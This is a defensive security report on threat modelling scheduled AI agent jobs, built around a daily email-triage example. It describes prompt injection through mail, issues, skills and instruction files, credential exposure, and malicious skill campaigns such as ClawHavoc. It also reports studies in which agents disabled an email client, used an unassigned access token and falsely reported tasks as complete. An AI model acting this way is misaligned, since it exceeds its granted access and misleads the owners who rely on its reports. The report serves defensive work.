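# Threat modelling scheduled AI agent jobs that run unattended

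## What an unattended agent job is and how one run proceeds

A scheduled agent job is a stored instruction that starts an AI agent at set times. The agent is a language model with tools, which are programs it can use to read mail, search the web, edit files or send messages. At each set time, a scheduler gives the agent a prompt that the job's owner wrote days or months earlier, along with any passwords and access keys the work needs. When the agent finishes, the scheduler sends the result to a chat, a file or another program. A run is one execution of the job, from its start to the delivery of its output. A run is unattended if no person is present to answer a question, approve an action or stop it.

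People use these jobs to prepare morning briefings, sort mail and bug reports, and monitor servers. The owner is asleep or busy while the job runs, so nobody is watching to stop the agent if it misreads an email. The owner has to plan for that mistake beforehand.

### From cron to scheduled agents

Cron is a Unix program that has started other programs at fixed times since the 1970s. Its user keeps a table with one line per job. Each line has five fields for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and weekday, followed by a command. A line that begins `0 7 * * 1-5` runs its command at 07:00 from Monday to Friday. Cron starts the command and does nothing further with it. A backup script under cron runs the same code each time, so anyone can find out what a future run could do by reading the code.

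With an agent there is no such code to read. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" for a system built on a language model that can plan and take actions towards a goal over several rounds. The model reads its input, chooses a tool, reads what the tool returns and chooses again, so nobody writes the sequence of actions in advance. When cron starts such an agent, the schedule is fixed, but the same prompt can lead to different commands on different days if, for example, the mail it reads has changed.

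This report uses one example job throughout. Every weekday at 07:00, an agent reads its owner's inbox and a public issue tracker, where anyone with an account can report a bug. It loads an email-triage skill (a reusable package of instructions for sorting mail) and updates a task file in a Git repository. It then posts a digest to a chat channel that the owner shares with colleagues.

This job is ordinary. Anthropic's suggested uses for its own scheduler include a task that reads newly opened issues every weeknight, labels and assigns them, and posts a summary to Slack.

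Two open-source agents have documentation detailed enough to show how such a job works internally. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, runs on the user's own machine or server and exchanges messages with the user through a terminal or a chat platform. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that also runs on the user's own devices. Its Gateway, a long-running process, connects a model of the user's choice to chat channels, files, tools and a scheduler.

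The large vendors offer similar scheduled agents. Anthropic runs saved prompts for Claude Code, its coding agent, on its own servers, and also offers a local version that runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake. OpenAI's *Automations* describes jobs for Codex, the company's coding agent, that either start fresh each time or resume an existing conversation. ChatGPT has its own scheduler, and OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists Gmail, Slack and GitHub among the apps its tasks can use. On GitHub, a repository owner can define an agent in a single text file, with the trigger, permissions and allowed write operations at the top and instructions in ordinary language below. GitHub's FAQ confirms that Claude Code can also run there on a daily schedule.

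### One run, step by step

Hermes keeps its jobs in one file, `jobs.json`. Each record holds a name, the job prompt, the schedule, the names of any skills, the delivery target (the chat, file or address that receives the output), the current state and the times of the last and next runs. A scheduler checks this file every 60 seconds. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, one check, or "tick", goes as follows:

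1. The scheduler takes a lock, so that two ticks cannot start the same job twice, and loads every record from the job table.
2. It picks out the due jobs, meaning those in the state "scheduled" whose next run time has arrived. At 07:00 on a Tuesday the triage job is one of them.
3. For each due job it opens a new agent session with no conversation history.
4. It loads the skills that the job names, in order, and places their text in the session as user messages.
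5. It gives the agent the job prompt, and the agent works until it produces a final response.
6. It sends that response to the delivery target.
7. It records the outcome, computes the next run time and sets the job back to "scheduled", or to "completed" if the job has used up its repetitions.

The list is slightly simplified. Hermes actually moves the next run time forward before it starts the agent, so that a job that crashes halfway does not start again at every restart and repeat half of its actions. Before the run, it also checks that the model key is valid, the skills have the files they need, and the chat platform is set up. If the check fails, Hermes sends the owner one alert and does not call the model. The check covers only readiness, so a job with a hostile skill and a working key passes it.

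More text can enter the prompt between steps 3 and 5. The owner can attach a script that runs first, and Hermes adds the script's printed output to the prompt. The owner can also chain jobs, so that one job's latest output goes in front of the next job's prompt.

Nearly all the risk is in step 5, where the agent may read forty emails and thirty issues, edit the task file, notice a mistake and edit it again. By default, Hermes doesn't limit how long this step takes. It stops an agent after 600 seconds without activity, but Nous Research notes that an agent that keeps calling tools can run for hours. OpenClaw's watchdog ends an isolated run after 60 minutes unless the job sets its own limit. A Hermes owner who is awake can cancel a run in progress, but this doesn't undo what the run has already done.

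A job scheduled for 07:00 may run later. If the machine is off until 11:00, Hermes counts a daily job's run as missed, because the grace period is two hours. By default, it makes up for a missed run once, as soon as the scheduler is back. The agent then reads four more hours of mail and issues than the owner intended, and it may edit the task file while the owner has it open.

### Session styles

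A session is the conversation the model receives, made up of earlier messages, tool results and the prompt. The choice of session determines what context a run starts with and who else sees its traces afterwards. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* distinguishes four session styles.

- In the main style, the scheduler puts a notice into the agent's principal conversation, and the agent deals with it there, with everything already said in that conversation in view.
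- In the current style, the run happens separately but reads the last part of the conversation in which the owner created the job, and it writes its final answer back into that conversation.
- In the isolated style, every run begins with a new transcript.
- In the custom style, the job has a named conversation of its own that carries over from run to run. OpenClaw suggests it for daily stand-up reports that build on the previous day's.

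An owner can end up with one of these styles without choosing it, because the default depends on how the job is created. A job set up in a chat defaults to current, while the same job entered at the command line without a conversation attached defaults to isolated.

If the triage job runs in the main session, a stranger's email enters the conversation that the owner keeps using for the rest of the day, and the run can access the owner's earlier private messages while it writes a digest for colleagues. An isolated run avoids both problems. In OpenClaw, a new isolated session also does not inherit any raised permissions or message routing that an earlier session of the same job had picked up.

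Each run starts a new conversation, but little else is isolated. Hermes still loads its memory files, where the agent keeps facts and preferences, and every run works on the same repository and inbox, so what one run writes can affect later runs. OpenAI's Codex likewise separates standalone automations from "thread" automations, which return to one conversation.

Thread automations resemble OpenClaw's heartbeat, a periodic turn in which the agent checks whether anything needs attention. In the OpenClaw version that Shapira and colleagues used, the heartbeat ran every 30 minutes by default and used the main session, whereas cron jobs could run in isolated sessions.

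### What creation fixes and what waits until the job fires

The owner creates the job once, and it then runs about 250 times a year. Much of the job can change between its creation and a given morning's run, because the job record stores many parts only as names or omits them. The table sorts the parts of a Hermes job by whether the record contains them, only names them, or omits them. It draws on the tick cycle above and on Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*.

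| Part of the job | Fixed at creation | Resolved when the job fires |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | The cron expression | The time zone, if the job names none |
| Job prompt | Its full text | Output of a pre-run script or an earlier job, if the owner attached one |
| Skills | Their names | The text of each skill file as it then stands |
| Memory files | Nothing | Their current contents |
| Project instruction files | A working directory, if the owner set one | The current contents of the files in it |
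| Mail, issues, web pages | At most, where to look | All of their contents |
| Model | A model name, if the owner pinned one | Otherwise the default for scheduled jobs, or the model the owner currently chats with |
| Tools | A list, if the owner gave one | Otherwise the current settings for scheduled runs |
| Delivery target | A platform name, an exact chat or the word "all" | The home channel behind a platform name; every connected home channel for "all" |

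Some of the late entries are easy to miss. If the owner switches the chat model on Thursday evening, perhaps to a cheaper one, the job that sorts the mail on Friday morning will use the new model too. A job that delivers to "all" starts posting to Telegram once the owner sets a Telegram home channel, even if nobody edits the job.

Other products differ in what they fix when a job is created and what they load at each run. A Claude Code cloud task keeps the model its owner picked at creation, but it clones its repositories again at the start of each run, normally from the default branch. It can use the skills committed there, so anyone who can merge into that branch can change how the task works. OpenClaw stores a tool policy with every new job that can run tools. If an agent created the job, the policy covers no more than the tools the agent had at the time. If the owner created it and named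 no tools, the policy is unrestricted.

Resolving a job's settings when it runs can also protect the owner. An OpenClaw job may request an access level for security work, but OpenClaw's *Automations* states that saving this choice grants no access. The job's access depends on the permissions in force when it runs, so a job that runs on Tuesday cannot use a permission withdrawn on Monday.

All this limits what an approval at creation can mean. When an OpenClaw agent proposes a job, it first restates the schedule and the task in plain words. The documentation's example is a summary every weekday at 07:00. If the owner agrees, the agent creates the job and immediately runs it once, with real delivery. OpenClaw's *How automations work* concludes that "what you approve is exactly what the schedule will produce".

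A live test is better than a preview, and it is nearly enough for the owner to approve the prompt and the delivery route. It is not enough to approve the rest of the job, because it only shows that the job works on the mail in the inbox at the time, with the model and skill version used in the test. The owner has not approved how the job will handle an email that a stranger sends later.

A cron line names a script by its path, so anyone who can edit the script can change what the job does on its next run. This is why administrators guard write access to such scripts. The triage agent decides what to do next from the text it reads, so sending it mail can be enough to change what it does, without permission to alter a program. This widens the set of people who can affect the job from those with an account on the machine to anyone with an email address.

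Under Anthropic's rules for cloud tasks, when a task fires, the session treats the saved prompt as its assignment. The trigger shows only that an authorised session stored that prompt earlier, so the prompt cannot count as the owner's approval of particular actions during the run.

Checks made when a job is created, like approval given at that point, cover only what exists at the time. Hermes scans a job's prompt for signs of injection and attempts to steal credentials when someone creates or edits the job. The scan can catch a prompt that is hostile from the start, but it can't check the issues the job will read next week. OpenAI advises Codex users to try the prompt by hand first and to review the first few outputs. This is useful for catching a badly worded prompt, but it helps against an attacker only if the attack arrives in the first few days.

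An owner can move the entries in some rows of the table to the left by pinning the model, listing the tools and naming one exact chat. The entry for mail and issues must stay in place because the job's purpose is to read new material.

### Threat modelling, prompt injection and the confused deputy

Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could damage a system. The analyst lists the assets, which are the things worth protecting, and marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or commands pass between parties with different authority. The analyst then names the possible attackers and traces the paths they could take across a boundary to an asset.

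In the triage job, the assets include the owner's correspondence, the repository, the credentials the run holds and colleagues' confidence in the digest. An email crosses a trust boundary when the agent reads it, because its sender has no authority over the owner's files. The digest crosses another when it goes to the channel, because the channel's members have no right to the owner's mail. One path to examine leads from a public issue through the model to the task file. Another leads from a private email through the model to the channel, and mail can leak this way without an attacker.

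Attackers who come in through text rely mostly on prompt injection, which is text in the agent's input that makes it follow the instructions of someone other than its owner. This is possible because the job prompt, the skill and the emails all reach the model as text in one context. Software can label an email as untrusted, but the model may still follow an instruction inside it, and no permission system determines whether it does in the way a file system determines who may open a file.

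The injected text lets its writer use somebody else's authority, a problem older than language models. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using authority it holds for a different purpose.

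The agent at 07:00 is a deputy of this kind. It can write to the repository, and it reads issues opened by strangers who cannot. Anthropic points out that commits from Claude's cloud tasks carry the owner's GitHub name and that Slack messages go out through the owner's account. Colleagues may therefore not notice that anything odd has happened.

Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to the request, so that the compiler could write the debugging output only with the user's own rights. This is harder to arrange for agents. With the compiler, it was always clear which file name came from the user. A triage run mixes the owner's request with text from dozens of strangers, and by the time it edits the task file, it may be unclear whose instructions the edit follows.

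### Who might cause harm

An outsider who writes content needs the least access, only an email address or an account on the issue tracker. They never touch the owner's machine and may not know the job exists, because text written to manipulate any agent that reads it can also work on this one. Shapira and colleagues call anyone without administrative control over an agent a non-owner, and they warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority. An email signed with the owner's name may come from someone else.

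A skill author is better placed to influence the agent than an email sender. In Hermes, the skill text comes before the job prompt and arrives as user messages, so it appears alongside the owner's instructions, whereas an email arrives later as a tool result. The skill author may be malicious, or may be honest but publish an update that does not suit this owner's job.

Anyone who can edit the job table can write the prompt directly, without injection. Hermes stores the table as a plain text file, so anyone who can write to the owner's files can edit it, as can malware running under the owner's account. Users can also add jobs that other people wrote. Hermes users can install a packaged profile that already contains jobs, and ChatGPT users can share a link to a task, whose instructions the recipient can read before scheduling a copy. Agents can also write jobs. Hermes lets an agent create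 and edit them in an ordinary chat, but not during a scheduled run unless the owner enables it.

Finally, the agent can do damage by mistake. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks probing a small group of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and unrestricted command-line access. In a dispute over keeping something confidential, one agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email client. In several other cases, agents reported a task as complete when the system's state showed otherwise.

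The study is exploratory and presents eleven selected cases, so it can't show how often such things happen. It also provides limited evidence about scheduled work, because people started most of the agents' actions and bugs often kept the scheduled jobs from running at all. Still, the false reports of success matter more for the triage job than they did in the laboratory, because a researcher could check what had happened, while the job's owner may read only the digest.

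Five questions are enough to trace how any of these people, or the agent's own errors, could reach something the owner values:

1. What can the job read? For the triage job this is at least the inbox and the tracker, and possibly everything else that its credentials open.
2. Which skills does it load, and who can change them?
3. What could mislead it, whether through a deliberate attack or an honest misunderstanding?
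4. What can it modify, besides the task file that it is supposed to modify?
5. Where does its output go, and who reads it there?

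## What the job can read

The triage job can read much more than the inbox and the issue tracker, and its access comes in three layers. Automatic context is the text that the scheduler gives the model on every run. Tool access covers what the agent can fetch on demand, such as files, mail and web pages. Account access covers everything that the agent's operating-system user or service account can open, whether or not the job needs it.

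The owner can read the full automatic context and list the tools on any given day. Account access is harder to survey because nobody granted it for this job, and the agent inherits it from the login it runs under.

### Automatic context

Even a new session of Nous Research's Hermes agent loads the memory files `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md`. Suppose the owner mentioned a medical appointment in a private chat in March, and the agent noted it in `USER.md`. When the triage job runs in October, that note is in its context while it writes a digest for colleagues.

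A job can also read its own earlier output. Hermes has a continuity setting that puts the job's latest output before the prompt, so that a digest doesn't repeat yesterday's issues. If the last run failed, its error report can appear there instead.

The job also reads the output of any pre-run script, which can include text written by anyone. For example, a script that prints new issues puts strangers' text straight into the prompt. But a script can also reduce what the job reads. If it prints only the sender, subject and date of each new email, the agent may not need a mail tool.

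### Tool access

An owner can limit a Hermes job's tool list to, for example, web and file tools without a terminal. Nous Research recommends this to save money on model calls, but it is also the easiest way to cut read access. The terminal is the most important tool to leave out because it can run any program on the machine. If it stays on the list, removing other tools does little to limit what the job can read.

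The owner can also set a working directory, where the file and terminal tools will start. Otherwise, they start wherever Hermes's background process started. Setting a working directory doesn't confine the tools to it. An optional Hermes setting confines the file tools' writes to chosen directories, but it doesn't restrict reads. An isolated session therefore limits which conversations are in the model's context, but doesn't change which files on the disk the job can read.

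A logged-in browser gives the agent broad read access. The agent sees each site as the owner does, including pages unrelated to the task. Nobody is there to type a password when a scheduled run starts, so the owner has to leave the session open between runs.

The agent reads many other sources, such as databases and issue trackers, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A separate program, the MCP server, offers tools that the agent discovers and calls through the protocol. The server may run on the owner's machine or elsewhere on the internet. What the server can read depends on its credential for the service behind it.

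*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a case similar to the triage job. An agent connects to GitHub's MCP server with a classic access token, an older kind of key that works in every repository its user can access. The token's broad "repo" permission gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. The agent needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise one repository's open issues. A newer, fine-grained token can limit it to reading that repository. The triage job would also need write access to the repository with the task file, but to no others.

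Files raise the same problem. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a file tool that can read the entire home directory when it needs only one project folder. If an agent has several such tools loaded, someone who manipulates it gains the access of all of them.

MCP servers are also programs. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found calls to network functions in 1,438 and to system resources in 1,237. It warns that a plugin can inherit broad system privileges with little isolation. The counts show what the code can call, which may be more than it calls in practice.

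Remote servers may also be open to strangers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 live servers. About 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service access to an account at another without sharing the password. Another 29% used fixed tokens or keys. Many required no authentication, and one of these let any visitor query more than 5,000 customer records. An owner who connects the triage job to a server like that may be exposing the server's data to strangers, whatever the agent does.

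### Account access

Hermes's file tools refuse to read certain files, including the `.env` files where developers keep passwords. Nous Research's *Security* acknowledges that a shell command can still print these files, because the terminal runs as the same operating-system user. Nous Research presents the refusals as protection against accidents and doesn't claim that they contain a hostile agent.

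A triage run with a local terminal could also read old conversations. Hermes keeps a database of past sessions in the owner's home directory, and it records the agent's commands exactly as they were run, including any credentials in them. The run could open that file even though Nous Research lists isolation between sessions among Hermes's security layers. A token the owner pasted into a command months earlier may still be readable from a session that starts with no history.

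Network access has a similar gap. By default, Hermes's web-reading tool refuses private addresses, such as those of an office wiki or a service on the same machine, but the terminal doesn't check for them. On a rented cloud machine, these addresses include the metadata service, from which programs can often obtain the machine's credentials. Nous Research advises owners to block that address at the network.

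An agent can find and use a credential that nobody assigned to its task. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, OpenCode found an access token and used it to reach a service in all five runs where it had no file of written rules. With the file, it never reached the service, though it tried once and a technical gate blocked it. Five runs of one agent can't show how common this is.

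The owner can limit the agent's access by running it under a separate user account that owns only the task repository, or in a container, an isolated environment with access only to the files mounted in it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey report, finds that companies' agents often use human or shared identities instead and inherit their permissions. OpenClaw's *Security* draws one trust boundary around each Gateway, so an owner shouldn't rely on separate sessions within a Gateway to keep two jobs apart.

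### Credentials in an unattended run

The triage job logs in to a mailbox, a repository and a chat service at 07:00 with nobody at the keyboard, so its credentials must already be on the machine. They are usually stored in environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it, or in files that a command-line program saved when the owner logged in.

Hermes strips its own secrets, such as the keys for the model provider and the chat platforms, from the environment of any script it runs for a job. How much else it removes depends on where the code runs.

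| Where the code runs | What Hermes withholds by default |
|---|---|
| Script attached to a job | Hermes's own credentials |
| Local terminal command | Hermes's own credentials |
| Code-execution tool | Variables with words such as KEY, TOKEN or PASSWORD in their names, and others without a known safe prefix |
| Local MCP server | Everything except basic system variables and those named in the server's own settings |
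| Terminal in a Docker container | All variables of the host machine |

If a script needs a token, the owner adds the variable's name to the `env_passthrough` list and stores the value separately. Hermes won't forward its own credentials even if they are listed, and it treats `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `GH_TOKEN` as its own. A skill can also declare the variables it needs, and Hermes forwards those that are set.

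This keeps a script from picking up the model provider's key by accident, but jobs can still reach other secrets. On an installation with a single profile, scripts inherit the variables from the owner's `.env` file, except those Hermes removes, so a database password in that file can reach a script without being on the list. The list also applies to the whole profile. If the owner adds a token for one script, terminal commands and the code-execution tool can read it too, so the agent can use it in any job where it has those tools.

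Stored logins bypass the variables. Nous Research suggests that scheduled jobs call GitHub through `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which uses its own saved login. This keeps the token out of the prompt but gives the job whatever access the owner granted at that login. Google access tokens work in much the same way. In a container, Hermes mounts the token file read-only, so the job can't change the file but can still use it to access the account. Without a container, the file is already accessible and no mount is needed.

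If Hermes has no login of its own for OpenAI's Codex or for Anthropic, it can use the ones that the Codex and Claude Code programs saved, unless the owner turns this off.

According to Nous Research, Hermes also scans tool output and redacts text that looks like a key before the model sees it. This makes a token less likely to end up in a digest. Redaction can't stop a command from using a token without printing it, and a password that looks like an ordinary word may get through.

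A stronger option keeps the real key out of the agent's environment. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, running on the host machine. The agent's container holds only a stand-in token, which the proxy replaces with the real key only in outgoing requests to hosts the owner has allowed. Someone who steals the token can do little with it elsewhere, but during the run a misled agent can still send requests through the proxy with the key's full authority.

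### Labelling sources by secrecy and authorship

A list of everything a job can read soon becomes too long to be useful. Labelling each source by how secret its contents are and who can write to it makes the list manageable. Both labels should reflect the worst case. One message with a login link makes an inbox highly secret, even if most of the other messages are newsletters. If anyone with an account can post to a tracker, it should be labelled as writable by outsiders, even if it is full of reports from colleagues.

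| Source | How secret | Who can write to it | What the owner should assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | High: private letters, contracts, login links | Anyone who has the address | Any message may be hostile, and it sits next to secrets |
| Public issue tracker | None, if the job's token opens nothing else | Anyone with an account | There is little to leak, but the text may try to steer the agent |
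| Repository with the task file | Medium: known to the owner and colleagues, if it is private | Anyone with push access, and the job itself | Task entries may contain strangers' text that the job copied in |
| Memory file | High: facts about the owner | The owner and the agent | It is as trustworthy as what the agent had read when it wrote there |

A source's label depends on what the job's credential lets it read there. A visitor without an account sees only the tracker's public issues. With the classic token from the GitHub example, the same connection can also access the owner's private repositories, so the second column changes from "none" to "high".

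The last two rows need a second check of who wrote the content they list. Outsiders don't have permission to edit the memory file, but the agent writes to it after reading mail, so text from a stranger's email can end up there.

The inbox needs the most care because it holds private information and outsiders can write to it. An attacker who posts on the public tracker still has to get the agent to open something private elsewhere. A private notes file contains secrets, but an attacker can't easily put instructions in it. If a job reads both the tracker and the notes, the owner can split it into two jobs, each with access to only one of them. Splitting doesn't help with an inbox, because the same read permission covers the attacker's message and the owner's private mail.

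Parkinson and colleagues have proposed a way to quantify this, but haven't yet tested it in practice. They say a session should never combine all three of these properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that can send something out or change something. If a session already has a share φ of the three, the cost of further access is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ). The factor is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third. Reading the tracker raises a run's factor to 1.5, while reading the inbox raises it directly to 3. The factors are arbitrary, as they accept for their costs in general, but the order is sensible.

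Under this scheme, a session keeps its properties after the access ends, because the model still has the text it read. A run that has read the mail therefore counts as holding secrets and being influenced by outsiders until its context is gone. The triage job then edits a repository and posts to a channel, so it could not run as designed. It would need an exception from the owner, or a trusted step that cleans the material and hands it to a separate session. A pre-run script that filters the mail can withhold the message bodies, and with them most of the secrets, but the job would still read subject lines written by strangers.

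### How much access goes unused

Trimming agents' access would break their work if they use nearly everything they can read, but would avoid most of the risk if they use only a small part. No known measurement from 2025 or 2026 compares the access deployed agents hold with the access they use. The published figures describe people, older automation or benchmark tasks.

The nearest evidence is Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). Oso, which sells permission software, looked at 2.4 million people and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications over 90 days, and reports that people used 4% of the permissions they held. Cyera, another security company, describes the same study differently, saying that only 4 in 100 workers did anything in most applications and that those workers used 17% of their permissions. If everyone held about the same number of permissions, the share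 used would be below 1%, so the 4% is only a rough guide. A permission that someone needs once a year can also look unused over 90 days. The result matters for agents mainly where they inherit a person's access.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Workflows are more like scheduled agent jobs than office workers are, because they also run unattended, but they follow fixed steps and the figure is four years old.

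Two figures published by security companies don't measure how much of its access a working agent uses. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, the head of Token Security discusses his company's finding that 65% of "agentic chatbots", meaning chat assistants that users have connected to company systems, have never been used and still hold live credentials. This figure points to forgotten access. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* finds that 18% of organisations have roles with seriously excessive permissions that Amazon's AI services can take on. The 18% includes any organisation with at least one such role.

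Laboratory work comes closer to the question. Parkinson and colleagues report a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, test the defences around an agent instead. They take 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, and generate tool calls that each task doesn't need. In one task the agent must read a landlord's notice, and an unneeded call would read a different file. They then ask each of five defences whether it would allow the call, and compute

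leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of the unneeded calls offered.

The defences varied widely in how much unneeded access they left open. Two of them differed by less than 0.009 in leakage but by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks they let the agent finish, so an owner can't infer how much unneeded access a job has from how well it works. The score is less informative about reading than about acting, because an unneeded read of the user's own data has a weight of 1, while an irreversible payment to someone else has a weight of 27.

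An owner can roughly measure how much unneeded access a single job has. The triage job does the same work every weekday, so a month of about 20 runs shows most of what it normally needs. The owner can compare the tools, folders and repositories in its session records with those its credentials open, and list the access to remove. This comparison misses anything the operating-system account can reach but the job never touched, so the owner also has to inspect the account itself.

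## Which skills and instruction files the job loads

The triage job reads email as material to sort, and its email-triage skill as directions for sorting it.

### How a skill enters a run

A skill is a folder whose main file, `SKILL.md`, explains a task in ordinary language. The folder may also hold reference documents, templates and scripts. At each run, Hermes looks up the folder by the name in the job record and loads `SKILL.md` ahead of the job prompt. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* gives the example of a job that loads one skill for searching research papers and another for writing notes, with a prompt to find three papers and write a note on each.

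According to Nous Research, a skill folder placed in the skills directory is available immediately, without registration, so anyone who can write files there can add a skill.

The job may also load skills that its record doesn't name. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of the public registry for OpenClaw skills, explains that an agent can choose a skill by its description and then read the whole file into its context. If the agent can do this during a scheduled run, the owner has to review every installed skill. There may be more to review after each Hermes update, which adds any newly bundled skills by default, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*.

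An agent's owner sets it up to follow instructions in skills, but not those in emails it reads, so the agent is less likely to resist a hostile skill than a hostile email. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills, describes how attackers exploit this by presenting reading passwords as login setup and collecting files as a way to give the agent context.

A skill's author can also act through scripts. Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and found code in 44.3% of them (*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, 2026). `SKILL.md` gives the command that starts a script, with blanks that the agent fills from the owner's request or from something it has read. The command runs with the owner's privileges, and its printed output goes back into the model's context. The model may never read the code, so a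 script can send a file to a stranger and still print a normal-looking answer.

### Project instruction files

Software projects often keep standing instructions for coding agents in a file named `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` or `.cursorrules`. By default, Hermes loads none of these files for a scheduled job. If the owner sets a working directory, Hermes adds any of these files it finds there to the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation.

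The owner of the triage job might set the working directory to the task repository so that the file tools start in the right place. A colleague with push access can then add a line to `AGENTS.md`, which the job will treat as an instruction once the change reaches the owner's copy of the repository. The job can also write to that repository, so it could edit its own instructions for the next run. An owner who doesn't need project instructions can leave the working directory unset and give the task file's full path in the job prompt.

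### How a skill can change after its review

The owner may review the triage skill only once, in March, but its text can change before a later run. An update to Hermes, for example, brings new versions of the skills that ship with it. According to Nous Research's *Bundled Skills Catalog*, an update preserves the owner's edits and deletions, so a small local edit can unintentionally keep a skill at its old version. A colleague can also commit a change to a repository that holds the skill, or an attacker can take over the publisher's account and release a hostile version under a trusted name.

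Hermes applies newly installed skills only to new sessions. This protects a conversation in progress but not a scheduled job, which picks up the change at its next run.

Some skills update themselves. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al.) describes one from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that runs unsupervised every few hours. It first checks a remote server for a newer version and, if there is one, overwrites its own instruction files. Whoever controls the server can redirect every agent that uses the skill, without publishing anything in a registry.

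New versions are common even among young skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that 41% of the 65,175 skills in a 22 June 2026 crawl of ClawHub had more than one version, although 63% of all the skills had been created only in March or April.

*SkillLifeBench* (2026) tested what happens when someone replaces a skill after a registry has accepted it. The replacements added 161 harmful outcomes across 231 matched pairs of runs, which used three small language models and a catalogue of 77 skills. Hash verification, which compares a skill's files with a fingerprint taken earlier, blocked the replacements.

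### Pins, hashes, read-only mounts and re-review

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version pin | New releases that arrive unnoticed | Different files under the same version number, and flaws in the pinned version |
| Content hash | Any change to the files it covers | Other files, and text that the skill fetches during a run |
| Read-only mount | A run that rewrites its own skills | Changes made outside the container, including updates |
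| Re-review on change | Harm that a reader can recognise | Well-hidden code, and changes in the services the skill uses |

A skill's files can change while its version number stays the same, but changing even one character gives them a different content hash. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a lockfile that lists each skill's version and hash, plus a hash of the whole list to reveal tampering. Someone who can rewrite the lockfile can also recompute that last hash, so the lockfile should be stored where the agent's account can't write.

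The proposed hash covers only the skill file, so a bundled script could change without changing the hash. An owner should hash the whole folder. Outside packages are harder to pin to one version. Li and colleagues note that authors publish skills without the lockfiles that mature package systems use. If a skill requires a package without specifying an exact version, a new installation can bring in different code while the skill's files still match their hash.

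Hashes also have to be checked before each run, because a check at installation wouldn't catch the Moltbook skill rewriting its files a week later. Neither check would catch a skill that downloads instructions straight into the model's context without changing its own files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found content from unverifiable outside addresses in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and in 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious.

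A Hermes owner can add the check to the job as a pre-run script. The script hashes the skill folder and compares the result with a stored value. If they differ, it prints a line that makes Hermes skip the agent for that run. Hermes doesn't report the skip, so the script should also alert the owner, who might otherwise notice only that the job's digest didn't arrive.

A read-only mount lets a container read the skills directory without changing it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that a person must approve any change to a loaded skill, and the changed skill must pass verification again before the next session. Under this rule, an agent running unattended at 07:00 could propose a change to its triage skill, but the change would have to wait until a person approved it.

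*@skills* (2026), a proposal for distributing skills, rejects pinning as "false safety", because a skill describes a live service and its instructions go out of date when the service changes. The proposal has users either follow the provider's current text or maintain their own local copy, which is itself a form of pin. A small file beside the copy records where it came from, so that an agent can compare it with the provider's version on request. There is still a case for pinning the skills an unattended job loads, because an outdated instruction will usually make the job fail or do poor work, while a hostile update can use all the job's credentials.

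The stronger objection to pinning is that it also blocks fixes. In another *SkillLifeBench* test, an update removed a planted marker from a skill. A policy that reused the existing version kept running the old skill after the update, while a policy that compared versions first switched to the new one. An owner who pins a skill therefore needs to check regularly for security fixes.

A skill can start to behave incorrectly even if its files never change. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, points out that changes in tools, data formats or outside services can invalidate a skill's assumptions, and that an attacker can cause these changes deliberately. For example, the triage skill might treat every message with a certain label as safe to archive. If the mail service later lets senders influence that label, a hash check won't detect the problem because the skill itself hasn't changed.

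### Malicious skills in public registries

In the best-known count, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported 341 as malicious. It attributes 335 of those 341 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The researcher Oren Yomtov worked on the audit with an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding, but Koi doesn't describe how it identified suspicious skills.

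The ClawHavoc skills looked professional, but their documentation included instructions to install a "prerequisite". On Windows, this was a program in a password-protected archive, which automatic virus scanners can't open. On a Mac, a script downloaded Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Seventeen of the skills offered to connect an agent to Gmail and other Google services, so someone setting up a triage job could plausibly have picked one.

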